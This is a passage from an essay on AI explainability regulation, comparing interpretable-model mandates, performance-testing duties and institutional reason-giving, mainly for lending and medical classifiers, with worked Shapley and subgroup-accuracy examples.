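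Earlier research also suggests that the loss in performance from using simpler, interpretable models is often small, though it varies. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study that found a limited loss in performance with interpretable models and another that found no direct trade-off between interpretability and performance in real policy settings.

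All this evidence comes from data in tables, where each column has a meaning, such as income or missed payments, whereas a single pixel in an image means almost nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far more accurate with images, and that interpretability is harder to define there. She thinks developers can still make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy, for instance by having a model compare new cases with old ones. A radiologist could look at the matching cases but, unlike a loan officer with a points table, could not recalculate the prediction by hand.

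Large language models have no readable equivalent. No model that a person could work through on paper can summarise a medical record or answer questions about a contract. Witzel and colleagues leave generative AI out of their proposals. Rudin's rule bars black boxes only where an equally good interpretable model exists, so it would permit them for such tasks and do nothing for the people affected by their use.

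### Unfair models, unclear definitions and gaming

Readable models can be unfair. A 1928 score for predicting parole violations added points if someone was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Witzel and colleagues illustrate readability with a loan rule that subtracts the applicant's age from their salary in thousands of dollars and approves the loan if the result is more than 20, so a 30-year-old needs to earn over $50,000 and a 60-year-old over $80,000.

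Rudin replies that people can find and debate bias more easily when they can read the model. This works for the age rule, where the problem is obvious, but reading a model is not always the best way to make it fairer. In FinRegLab's 2023 tests, the traditional approach of identifying the inputs behind a racial disparity and removing or adjusting them reduced accuracy and barely improved fairness. Automated searches that generated many alternative models did better on both. Lenders can combine readable models with automated fairness methods, since *findr* penalises differences between groups' scores during training and still keeps a readable formula.

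A legal requirement would also need a test of readability, and researchers have not agreed on one. Lipton's point about long formulas means the type of model cannot be the test. Billa and colleagues say nobody can compare interpretability objectively across different types of model, so they used stand-ins such as the number of branches in a decision tree. Rudin agrees that no single definition can cover every field. Regulators could still set a test for one kind of decision, for example that a trained loan officer must be able to calculate any applicant's score by hand in ten minutes. Such a test would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could tell whether it had passed.

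Companies also argue that people will game rules they can see. Rudin answers that this usually means the model is badly designed, because raising a credit score should require becoming a better borrower. Some inputs meet that standard, such as payment history, which people improve mainly by paying on time. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) lists it as a common input, along with the number of recent credit applications, which someone could reduce by waiting a few months without becoming any more likely to repay. Gaming is a stronger objection in fraud detection, where criminals could use published rules to avoid being caught. An organisation could show a readable model only to regulators there, much as Lazar suggests, although Rudin would still call a secret model a black box.

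### Where the rule would be practical now

The proposal suits decisions that use a modest number of meaningful facts, such as predicting rearrest or scoring ordinary loan applications. The case is strong for arrest predictions like those in Broward County, because three rules did about as well as a secret model with more than 130 factors.

In lending, the rule would often preserve what banks already do. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) finds that logistic regression and similar models are still the most widely used for predicting defaults, mainly because people can interpret them. According to Zhao and Cochran, lenders that have moved to machine learning commonly combine limits on the model with post-hoc explanations. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* describes one such limit, which prevents a higher income from ever increasing the predicted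 risk. This removes some strange results, but a model with a thousand trees is still too long to read.

The strict rule might not stop a bank from using such a model. XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression was small but statistically significant, so the bank could argue that the readable model did not perform equally well. Regulators would have to decide how much accuracy to give up and whether the bank had tried enough readable alternatives. Rudin's weaker rule only requires the bank to run the comparison and report the results, so regulators would not have to make the first decision, and the rule is practical now for any decision based on tabular data.

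Some lenders compromise by using what FinRegLab calls a "second look", in which a machine-learning model reviews applications that a traditional points table has declined. If the second model can only turn refusals into approvals, it can help people whose scores in the table are too low. Anyone still refused can see exactly how they lost points in the table, but not why the second model didn't change the result.

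## The case for requiring proof of performance instead

A regulator could also let the developer choose the model and require proof that the model works. The bank could then use a neural network that nobody can read, provided it had shown that the network predicts missed repayments well among the people who apply. The bank would not have to explain a refusal. Most of the arguments for this approach come from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they cannot explain.

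### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

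The philosopher Alex London used such examples in 2019 to argue that medical AI needs proof of accuracy more than explanations. Where nobody understands the causes of a disease well, a rule that favours explainable systems over more accurate ones can harm patients, because a less accurate system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, connects this view to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right result often enough. By the same reasoning, a bank would be justified in refusing a loan if it had consistently applied a procedure that is usually right.

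Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a doctor could reasonably believe a system that nobody understands. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses has that kind of record, medical staff can believe that the dose it gives is right. Four kinds of evidence can establish the record:

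- checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether its results depend on some quirk of the model
- its history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a post-hoc explanation could serve the same purpose. A heat map meant to show how a model classified a mole comes from another program, and the doctor needs some reason to trust that program too.

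Their conclusion is about belief, and a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable system finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the system, and both are trying to keep the baby safe. Similarly, a bank could prove that applicants who score 20 miss repayments twice as often as those who score 50 without showing that it should refuse the applicants who score 20.

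### What doctors gain from an explanation

Two papers from 2021 apply the argument to clinicians' tools. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients, and recommends thorough validation of the model instead. Ghassemi still thinks explanations can help people audit and monitor systems to catch flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks.

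In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how a model works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, even when an expert can see no reason for the difference. After a mistake, an inaccurate explanation can send investigators in the wrong direction. A legal requirement could also discourage developers from using the complex models that perform best on images and genetic data. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but they trust those drugs because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved them and other experts have examined them. Babic and colleagues think doctors should trust medical AI on similar grounds.

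Other researchers still want explanations. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, calls explainability "a clinical and ethical imperative" while accepting that explanations may be unstable or misleading. It relies on clinicians to deal with those faults, which is a weak safeguard if the explanations have made them overconfident.

The 2021 criticism concerns post-hoc explanations, so it does not count against interpretable models. Babic and colleagues prefer an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, for deciding who gets a scarce resource such as a dialysis machine. Patients competing for a machine need to know the rules in advance, and they may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for that. Lending is closer to this case than to reading a heart trace, because a bank also applies rules to applicants it can refuse.

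### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that guidelines are wrong to require AI itself to be explainable, because the need for an explanation depends on the particular decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A parent can demand a reason when a child hits her brother, but "I don't know" is a good answer when she suddenly starts dancing. A requirement that covered every AI system would rule out useful tools whose outputs need no explanation.

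One of Robbins's examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it can do no harm, because if it misses a case the operator is no worse off than before, though he acknowledges a worry that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the system detects one. Another example is a classifier that uses photographs to identify moles that need a biopsy. Dermatologists find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, so Robbins sees no reason to demand more of a classifier that outperforms them.

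Robbins reaches the opposite conclusion about loans. He argues that a refusal needs an explanation, so a bank should not leave the decision to an opaque model. His argument therefore supports proof of performance for some uses of AI and a ban on opaque models for others.

He also thinks explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. To judge whether the reasons for a refusal are acceptable, someone at the bank must already know which considerations are acceptable, and he says the bank could then write those into an ordinary program. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people may know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, then use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This answers Robbins but doesn't justify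 a black box, since the programs that Rudin describes can learn weights for a points table that anyone can read.

### What a performance duty would contain

A law based on this approach would need to say what counts as proof. Huang and Grote place the burden on developers and the organisations that use their models, because ordinary people cannot evaluate a model's reliability themselves. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, calls for tests on data from outside the original study, tests on new patients as they arrive, and attention to results for subgroups. For two systems, the main duties might look like this:

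| Duty | Mole classifier | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the population affected | Patients at the kinds of clinic that will use it | People who apply to this lender |
| Report results by subgroup | Missed cancers by skin tone, age and sex | Defaults and mistaken refusals by group |
| Run a trial where possible | Compare patients' health with and without the tool | Lend to a random sample of people the model would refuse |
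| Monitor after release | Retest when cameras or patients change | Retest when the economy changes |
| Report incidents | Tell the regulator about serious missed cancers | Tell the regulator about faults that caused wrongful refusals |

The regulator could also approve each system only for the task its developer had tested, just as it approves a drug for particular conditions.

Trials would matter in lending because a bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model can therefore wrongly reject thousands of reliable borrowers and still have an excellent record on the loans the bank made. Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants would expose the mistake, though some would default, and the bank would need safeguards against giving people debts they could not afford.

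The EU's AI Act already requires much of this for high-risk systems. Providers must test a system against measures they set in advance, use suitably representative data, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. Where appropriate, their instructions must also state how well the system works for particular groups. The Act combines these duties with a right to an explanation in Article 86, so legislators can require both.

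Medical-device regulators also broadly rely on proof of performance, but often with less evidence than supporters of this approach want. Manufacturers in both the US and the EU must report serious harm linked to their devices, and EU law requires a clinical evaluation before sale and surveillance afterwards. The FDA has approved or cleared many devices that use black-box models, so it does not require a model to be readable. However, Babic and colleagues found in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) route. This route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and it usually involves no clinical trial. Babic and colleagues wanted the FDA to put more emphasis on well-designed trials, at least for some of the riskier devices. The comparison with approved drugs is much less reassuring for a device that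 has not been through a clinical trial.

### How a good average can hide a bad failure

Robbins notes that the mole classifier performs poorly on dark skin. The following invented figures show how such a failure could pass unnoticed. A developer tests a classifier on 10,000 moles, of which 1,000 are cancerous:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles tested | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |
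| Cancers | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Cancers caught | 912 | 16 | 928 |
| Harmless moles correctly cleared | 8,208 | 342 | 8,550 |
| All moles classified correctly | 95.0% | 89.5% | 94.8% |
| Share of cancers caught | 95.0% | 40.0% | 92.8% |

The classifier is right about 94.8 per cent of moles and catches 92.8 per cent of cancers, but it misses 24 of the 40 cancers on darker skin. The overall figure hides this because it is an average weighted by the size of each group:

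$$0.96\times 95.0\%+0.04\times 89.5\%\approx 94.8\%$$

Even if the classifier got every mole on darker skin wrong, its overall accuracy would be 91.2 per cent. Reporting accuracy for each group would help only a little. Its 89.5 per cent accuracy on darker skin looks tolerable because most moles are harmless and the classifier clears nearly all of those. A regulator would have to ask for the share of cancers caught in each group.

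The test must also include enough people from small groups. If the developer had tested 1,000 moles in the same proportions, only four would have been cancers on darker skin. A classifier that detects 40 per cent of such cancers would have about an 18 per cent chance of detecting at least three of those four, and so might look adequate by luck.

An explanation of a single result would probably not reveal this failure. A heat map might highlight the border of a missed mole, just as it does for moles the classifier gets right. The classifier is bad at recognising cancer on dark skin, but, as Robbins points out, it does not use skin colour as a reason to call a mole harmless. Once subgroup testing had found the problem, explanations might help the developer find the cause, such as reliance on contrast between the mole and the surrounding skin.

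Explanations can sometimes reveal faults that performance tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier could have passed a test on more photographs with the same pattern of snow, but explanations helped people notice that it was relying on the snow. A test that separated photographs by background would also have exposed this, but only if someone had thought to check the background. Subgroup testing can find failures only in the groups that people choose to compare. Explanations are therefore useful to developers and auditors even if the law requires only test results.

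### When a model passes the wrong test

Huang and Grote point out that evidence of reliability concerns a model's overall track record, whereas someone contesting a decision needs information about their own case. A good record does little to help an applicant with somebody else's debt on file, for example. A duty to prove performance would therefore need to come with at least a right to see and correct personal data.

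The track record may also come from the wrong population. In a standard test, the developer runs the model *f* on *n* cases whose correct answers are known and averages the errors:

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a case, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer, and *L* measures how bad the model's error is. The result is a good estimate of future error if *n* is large enough and future cases resemble the test cases. Calculating it doesn't require understanding *f*, so the argument for performance testing works for opaque models. But the calculation can't detect when new cases start to differ from the test cases.

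*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, gives an example in which a cancer model learns that people in a postcode near a toxic factory are more likely to have severe disease. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model keeps diagnosing severe cancer there. Some patients then have surgery they don't need. Their doctors may never notice, because a patient who recovers after the removal of a harmless tumour looks like a success. The paper argues that only a randomised trial can reveal this overtreatment. It adds that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, since aspirin keeps working in the same way while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

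Accuracy also doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a proxy for health needs. If one group of patients gets less care than equally sick people elsewhere, its costs will be lower, and a model that predicts costs perfectly will rank its needs too low. The model will still pass every test against recorded costs. A lender could make a similar mistake by using predictions of which customers will be profitable to judge who can afford a loan. To catch this, a regulator would need to know what the developer trained the model to predict and why, which is a matter of transparency and doesn't require an explanation of any output.

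### The decision is more than the model

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but thinks the critics of explainability have measured the wrong outcome. They judge the accuracy of the AI system, but in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, mainly because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those helped by a system that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those helped by one that was 75 per cent accurate.

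These results show that testing a model alone is not enough, but they are not yet evidence in favour of explanations. Buijsman concedes that the common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, and suggests this is because they do not give people real understanding. A regulator could respond by testing the person and the model together. Babic and colleagues already ask for this, saying the FDA should look at how a system performs when its intended users operate it.

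His second point is harder to answer with a better trial. The quality of decisions over time depends on people finding and correcting mistakes. An applicant might agree with every fact in the file and still think the bank reasoned badly from them, for example by treating a student loan like a gambling debt. The applicant can't argue against that reasoning without knowing what it was.

Buijsman does not conclude that organisations must stop using opaque AI. He admits that if an opaque system still produces better results after all these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. What he wants is for people to be able to explain the final decision, which is often possible if the AI has a different role. He describes three arrangements:

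- A sepsis system suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and a warning from either led to further tests. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved work.
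- A health insurer lets AI approve straightforward claims. Staff examine all the others without its help and end up paying many of them.

A bank could copy the insurer by automatically approving applicants with high scores and sending the rest to a loan officer who cannot see the score. Anyone refused would then get reasons from the person who made the decision. But the officer would know that the model had not approved the application, and might hold that against the applicant. The officer might also predict repayment less accurately than the model. The bank would therefore have to test the whole arrangement, including how often its officers refuse people who would have repaid.

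## The case for requiring reasons and accountability from institutions

Testing a bank's whole lending process shows how often it wrongly refuses people, but not who must correct those mistakes. Some lawyers and computer scientists think the law should focus on that responsibility. They argue that a refused applicant needs a decision the bank can justify and someone accountable for it, and that explaining the model's calculations provides neither.

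*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying with a company that lays off staff. The company explains the layoffs by saying that it no longer needs the staff. It justifies the layoffs by adding that a recession has sharply reduced customer demand. Anyone who doubts the justification can check whether demand fell and ask whether the company should have saved money some other way.

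### What an individual right leaves undone

A right to an explanation leaves each person to request the explanation, understand it and start a challenge. Edwards and Veale (2018) doubted in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that many people would do this. Europeans already had a right to see the data that organisations held about them, but using that right took so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders did so effectively. The CJEU has since confirmed the right to an explanation, but the claimant, CK, waited more than five years for that ruling.

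An explanation also comes after the refusal, and one applicant's explanation cannot show a pattern that appears only across thousands of applicants. Edwards and Veale compare the right to an explanation with consent to data sharing, which has become a formality that protects companies because hardly anyone reads privacy policies and nobody can negotiate them. They warn of a similar "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives the illusion of a remedy.

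They would keep the right but pay more attention to duties that do not depend on the person affected. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks of high-risk data processing before it begins, and consult the regulator if it cannot reduce them enough. People can also authorise an outside body, such as a campaign group, to complain for them. Countries may let such groups act without authorisation, which suits harms that no single applicant would notice.

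These alternatives have weaknesses too. Organisations do not have to publish their risk assessments, and data protection authorities often lack money and technical staff. Certification schemes are reluctant to punish the companies they certify because they depend on those companies' fees. Edwards and Veale cite TrustE, a privacy seal with a long history of overlooking serious breaches by its members.

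### How an explanation can shift the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. How much people blame someone depends partly on that person's reasons for acting. If a model appears to give reasons for refusing a loan, people may treat it as the decision-maker and overlook the company that built it.

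Experiments support part of this argument. People blame AI systems for harm, and in one study they blamed systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and colleagues infer that adding an explanation increases the blame, but they did not test this. They base the inference on general research on blame, which finds that people blame an agent more when it seems to act intentionally or to be able to prevent the harm.

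Blame can also fall on the applicant. An explanation such as "With average debt, you would have got the loan" suggests that the applicant controlled the result, even if they have no realistic way to reduce the debt. The loan officer may also be blamed for a developer's mistakes, because people who use a system are closest to its decisions. Companies can deliberately encourage these impressions. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect act.

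Much of this depends on how the explanation is worded. "The model took off 22.5 points for debt" presents the algorithm as the decision-maker, whereas "We treat this much debt as a serious risk" shows that the bank made the choice. Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations avoid presenting the algorithm as an agent. They also prefer interpretable models, which draw more attention to the developer's choices.

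Lima and colleagues' main remedy is reviewability, a framework that other researchers had proposed. The organisations involved keep records from the decision to commission a system through to any later investigation. If the model gives debt too much weight, a reviewer can find out who chose the training data, who approved the tests and who ignored complaints. Lima and colleagues also want binding regulation, because companies might offer explanations voluntarily to avoid stricter rules. They think responsibility should usually rest with the developers, who profit from the system and can best afford to compensate people, though they accept that others may share it.

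O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, uses a three-part account of accountability in which somebody provides information about a system, a forum evaluates it, and consequences follow. When only the developer uses the explanations, the developer does all three. A letter explaining a refusal gives the applicant information, but the applicant can do nothing about a problem it reveals unless an ombudsman, court or regulator can examine the refusal and change it.

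### What giving reasons does in law

Courts and government agencies gave reasons long before anyone built a neural network. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find four functions in this practice:

- **Better decisions.** People who must write down their reasons tend to think more carefully, and a judge may find that a ruling is impossible to defend on paper.
- **Respect.** Reasons treat the person affected as someone who can understand and criticise a decision.
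- **Due process.** Reasons help the person decide whether to appeal, and let a reviewer retrace the decision.
- **Authority.** Reasons make an institution more accountable, lead people to accept its decisions as legitimate, and show them how to behave in future.

They then ask which of these an explanation from a method such as SHAP can fulfil when the recipient is an ordinary person. The explanation does not improve the decision, because having to explain a result does not push a model to produce a more defensible one. They doubt that a machine's output can express respect. The explanation also does little for due process. It gives only clues to how the model reached its output, which usually need an expert to interpret, and it does not show that the decision was right.

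The remaining function is authority. Explanations can make people trust a system, even one that does not deserve it, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider this dangerous when the other three functions are missing. They cite a review of several decades of research on explanations, up to 2017, which found that interest in showing how systems work had levelled off or fallen, while interest in persuading users and increasing their trust had grown sharply.

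Their argument about better decisions is incomplete, however. A duty to give reasons puts no pressure on the model, but people choose its inputs and the pass mark, and they may choose differently if they know that applicants will see the reasons. The US Senate argued in 1976 that having to explain refusals would discourage lenders from discriminating. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one lender who says the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that such an effect is possible but want evidence for it, and one lender's testimony is weak evidence.

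They also discuss juries, which decide whether people go to prison but usually give no reasons. The law controls juries in other ways, such as requiring them to deliberate until they all agree. This suggests that reasons are one way to control a decision-maker's discretion, and that the law can sometimes do without them if other controls are strong enough. A supporter of performance testing could use the same example to defend a well-tested model that nobody can explain.

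### Finding a result and defending it

Most of these criticisms concern the raw output of explanation methods. A bank's staff could write a better letter, and Górski argues that EU law should require one. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a result, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but the written judgment has to rest on law and evidence. In Górski's view, consumers need a justification of the decision, whereas methods such as LIME and SHAP describe how the system reached it.

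He compares a credit score to an expert's testimony. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank should not justify a refusal by saying that the applicant scored 20. It should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. Under European data protection guidance, an organisation should also say which kinds of data it used and why they are relevant.

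Górski calls this "justifiable AI" and thinks the Consumer Credit Directive already requires it, because lenders must explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. That reading is possible but ambitious, since a lender could explain what a score means and how it affected the decision without justifying the use of the score.

Two letters to the refused applicant show what would change. The first reports the Shapley shares:

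> Your application scored 20 points. The average applicant scores 60, and we approve applications that score at least 50. Your income lowered your score by 17.5 points and your debt lowered it by 22.5.

The second uses an invented lending rule:

> We do not lend if debt repayments would take more than 40 per cent of a borrower's income. You earn £2,000 a month and already repay £700. This loan would add £200, bringing your repayments to 45 per cent of your income. We set the limit because borrowers above it have missed payments three times as often as those below it. The £700 figure comes from your credit file. If that figure is wrong, or you think we should make an exception, you can write to Anna Reed, who can reverse this decision.

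The first letter may describe the score accurately, but it gives the applicant little to argue with. The applicant might challenge the second by replying that £300 of the repayments belong to somebody else, that the new loan would pay off an old one, or that the limit is unreasonable for someone who pays no rent. The second letter also names a person with the power to act on the reply.

### Invented and empty reasons

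The second letter may be false, though. The bank's model gave the applicant 20 points, and nothing in the letter shows that the 40 per cent limit affected that score. Someone could have looked for a respectable reason after the score had already determined the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research showing that, in some cases, people can find a statistically defensible explanation for almost any decision.

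A reviewer could check the reason given in the letter by looking at other applicants whose repayments would have taken 45 per cent of their income. If the bank lent to those who scored above 50, it refused this applicant for some reason other than the limit. The applicant could not run this check alone, because it requires seeing other people's files.

Górski's comparison with judges does not fully resolve the problem. Appeal courts examine judges' reasons, so a judge who reached a verdict by intuition still has to justify it to a court that can overturn it. US courts also examine the reasons of government agencies, which must show a rational link between the facts and their choice. Refused borrowers seldom get a comparable review of the lender's reasons. Existing law also limits how far a lender's stated reasons can differ from how it reached the decision, because both the CJEU and US credit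 law rule out reasons that played no part in it.

The comparison with expert witnesses also favours technical knowledge. Just as a judge needs grounds for accepting an expert's opinion, a bank needs grounds for accepting a model's score. It could get them from performance tests or from understanding the model. If it has neither, its only justification is that it trusts the software.

Institutions also give empty reasons when they could give real ones. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk scores contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on the scores because a computer had produced them. Large language models could make empty reasons harder to recognise. Górski accepts that such a model could use an applicant's file and the output of an explanation method like SHAP to write a "seemingly convincing" justification. He suggests adding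 expert-written rules to keep the justification accurate. Even an accurate justification would lose one benefit of giving reasons if no one at the bank had thought about them before refusing the applicant.

A law that required justifications would therefore have to require honest ones. It could make the bank record its rule before deciding, apply the rule consistently and give a reviewer access to similar cases.

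### Duties with a stated purpose

Many supporters and critics of explainability agree that the law should specify what an explanation is for. Nannini and colleagues want policymakers to specify the audience for explanations. *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare* (Dekker, 2022) opposes broad explainability requirements and proposes specific objectives instead.

O'Shaughnessy's five case studies show how much the purposes of explanation differ. US credit law requires lenders to give consumers specific reasons for refusing credit. Federal guidance, as it stood in 2023, encouraged banks to let independent staff challenge their models. The other cases are Colorado's rules on discrimination by insurers, a proposed EU directive meant to help people sue over harm from AI, and an Idaho law on tools that assess defendants before trial. A bank's own reviewers can learn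 from several imperfect explanations by treating each one as a clue, but the reasons in a refusal letter have to be right the first time.

Edwards and Veale describe a 2016 French law that specifies what public bodies must explain when they use an algorithm to help make a decision. On request, they must say how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from. Where appropriate, they must also give the weight of each factor in the case of the person concerned. The law does not cover private lenders.

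Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to turn the AI Act's general wording into specifications of this kind. They first decide which properties each article requires. For Article 86, an explanation must include all the inputs that mattered and no others, stay stable when the case changes slightly, be short, and resist manipulation to some extent. The technical documentation required by Article 11 needs more detail and does not have to be short.

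They then rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and calculate a score for method *a* under article *r*:

$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\frac{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s\,q_{a,s}}{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s}$$

*q* is the rating divided by 5, and λ is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. The formula averages the properties within each of *m* groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), then averages the groups. A method that produces the wrong kind of explanation scores zero. LIME, for instance, scores zero for Article 11 because it explains single outputs, while the article concerns the whole model.

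DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, gets 1 for stability and 4 for resisting manipulation. Its robustness under Article 86 is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. The same calculation for four of the methods gives:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (shortness) | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
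| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for Article 11 and for Articles 13 and 14. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings. The ratings are less reliable than the weights because ChatGPT produced the first estimates, although Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after checking the research. They say the scores only compare these methods with one another and do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's rating of 4 for stability seems too high, given how much Hwang and colleagues' two runs differed.

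The scoring leaves out whether an explanation works for the person who receives it. The first letter to the applicant would do well because it uses SHAP, although the second is far easier to challenge. DiCE scores lower, although the CJEU suggested an explanation much like a counterfactual. A useful duty would therefore name a standard of proof along with the purpose and audience. For the loan, it might look like this:

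| Purpose | Audience | What the bank provides | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find wrong data | Applicant | Figures used and their sources | The figures match the sources and the model's inputs |
| Contest the refusal | Applicant and independent reviewer | The rule, the reason for it and the relevant facts | The bank treated similar applicants the same way |
| Know when to override a score | Loan officer | Signs that the score may be wrong | Officers decide better with this information than without it |
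| Find unfair patterns | Regulator | Results by group and access to the model | The regulator's own tests confirm the results |

The law would also need a rule for cases where the proof is missing. Edwards and Veale describe a 1993 Scottish case about compensation for land, in which one side relied on a figure from a complex computer system. The tribunal had too little evidence of how the system had calculated the figure, so it was unwilling to let the figure influence the result. It did not order anyone to disclose more. If lending law worked the same way, a bank that could not support its reasons would have to reconsider the application without the score.

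## Do explanations describe what the system did?

Every legal use of an explanation of an output depends on whether the explanation accurately describes what the system did. Suppose a bank blames a refusal on debt when the model was really reacting to income. The applicant may spend a year's savings paying off a credit card and still be refused the next time. An appeal about the wrong factor will also fail, and a loan officer who believes the false explanation may override the wrong scores. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add that a company could devise a false explanation to make its decision impossible to contest.

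A bank can easily check the statement "With average debt, this application would have scored 50" by running the model once, but nobody can check "Debt was the main reason" until the bank defines "main". Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into three parts: the explanation names only inputs that influenced the result, includes all of them, and covers the model's whole rationale. A short refusal letter might meet the first two conditions, but covering the whole rationale would make it long.

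### How the comparison can change the main reason

The Shapley shares calculated earlier, −17.5 for income and −22.5 for debt, compared the applicant with the average applicant, who scores 60. The bank could equally use the average approved applicant, who scores 80. This person earns far more than the average applicant and owes slightly more. The bank runs the same model on the four new combinations:

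| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved person's | Approved person's | 80 |
| Applicant's | Approved person's | 40 |
| Approved person's | Applicant's | 70 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 20 |

As before, each share is the average over the two possible orders:

- income: ½(40 − 80) + ½(20 − 70) = ½(−40) + ½(−50) = −45
- debt: ½(70 − 80) + ½(20 − 40) = ½(−10) + ½(−20) = −15

The shares add up to −60, the difference between 20 and 80. Debt had the larger share in the first comparison, but now income's share is three times as large as debt's, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations are correct, so no test of faithfulness can show which factor is the real main reason.

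Lenders face this choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method for writing refusal notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The method groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and calculates each factor's Shapley share against an approved reference profile. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes its reference cases from real applicants with passing scores, and acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not dictate that choice. It also warns that a large share for a group of inputs does not determine which input to name. A large share for revolving credit, such as credit cards, could come from a high balance, a low limit, or using too much of the limit.

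US rules leave the choice open too, since the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one comparison group.

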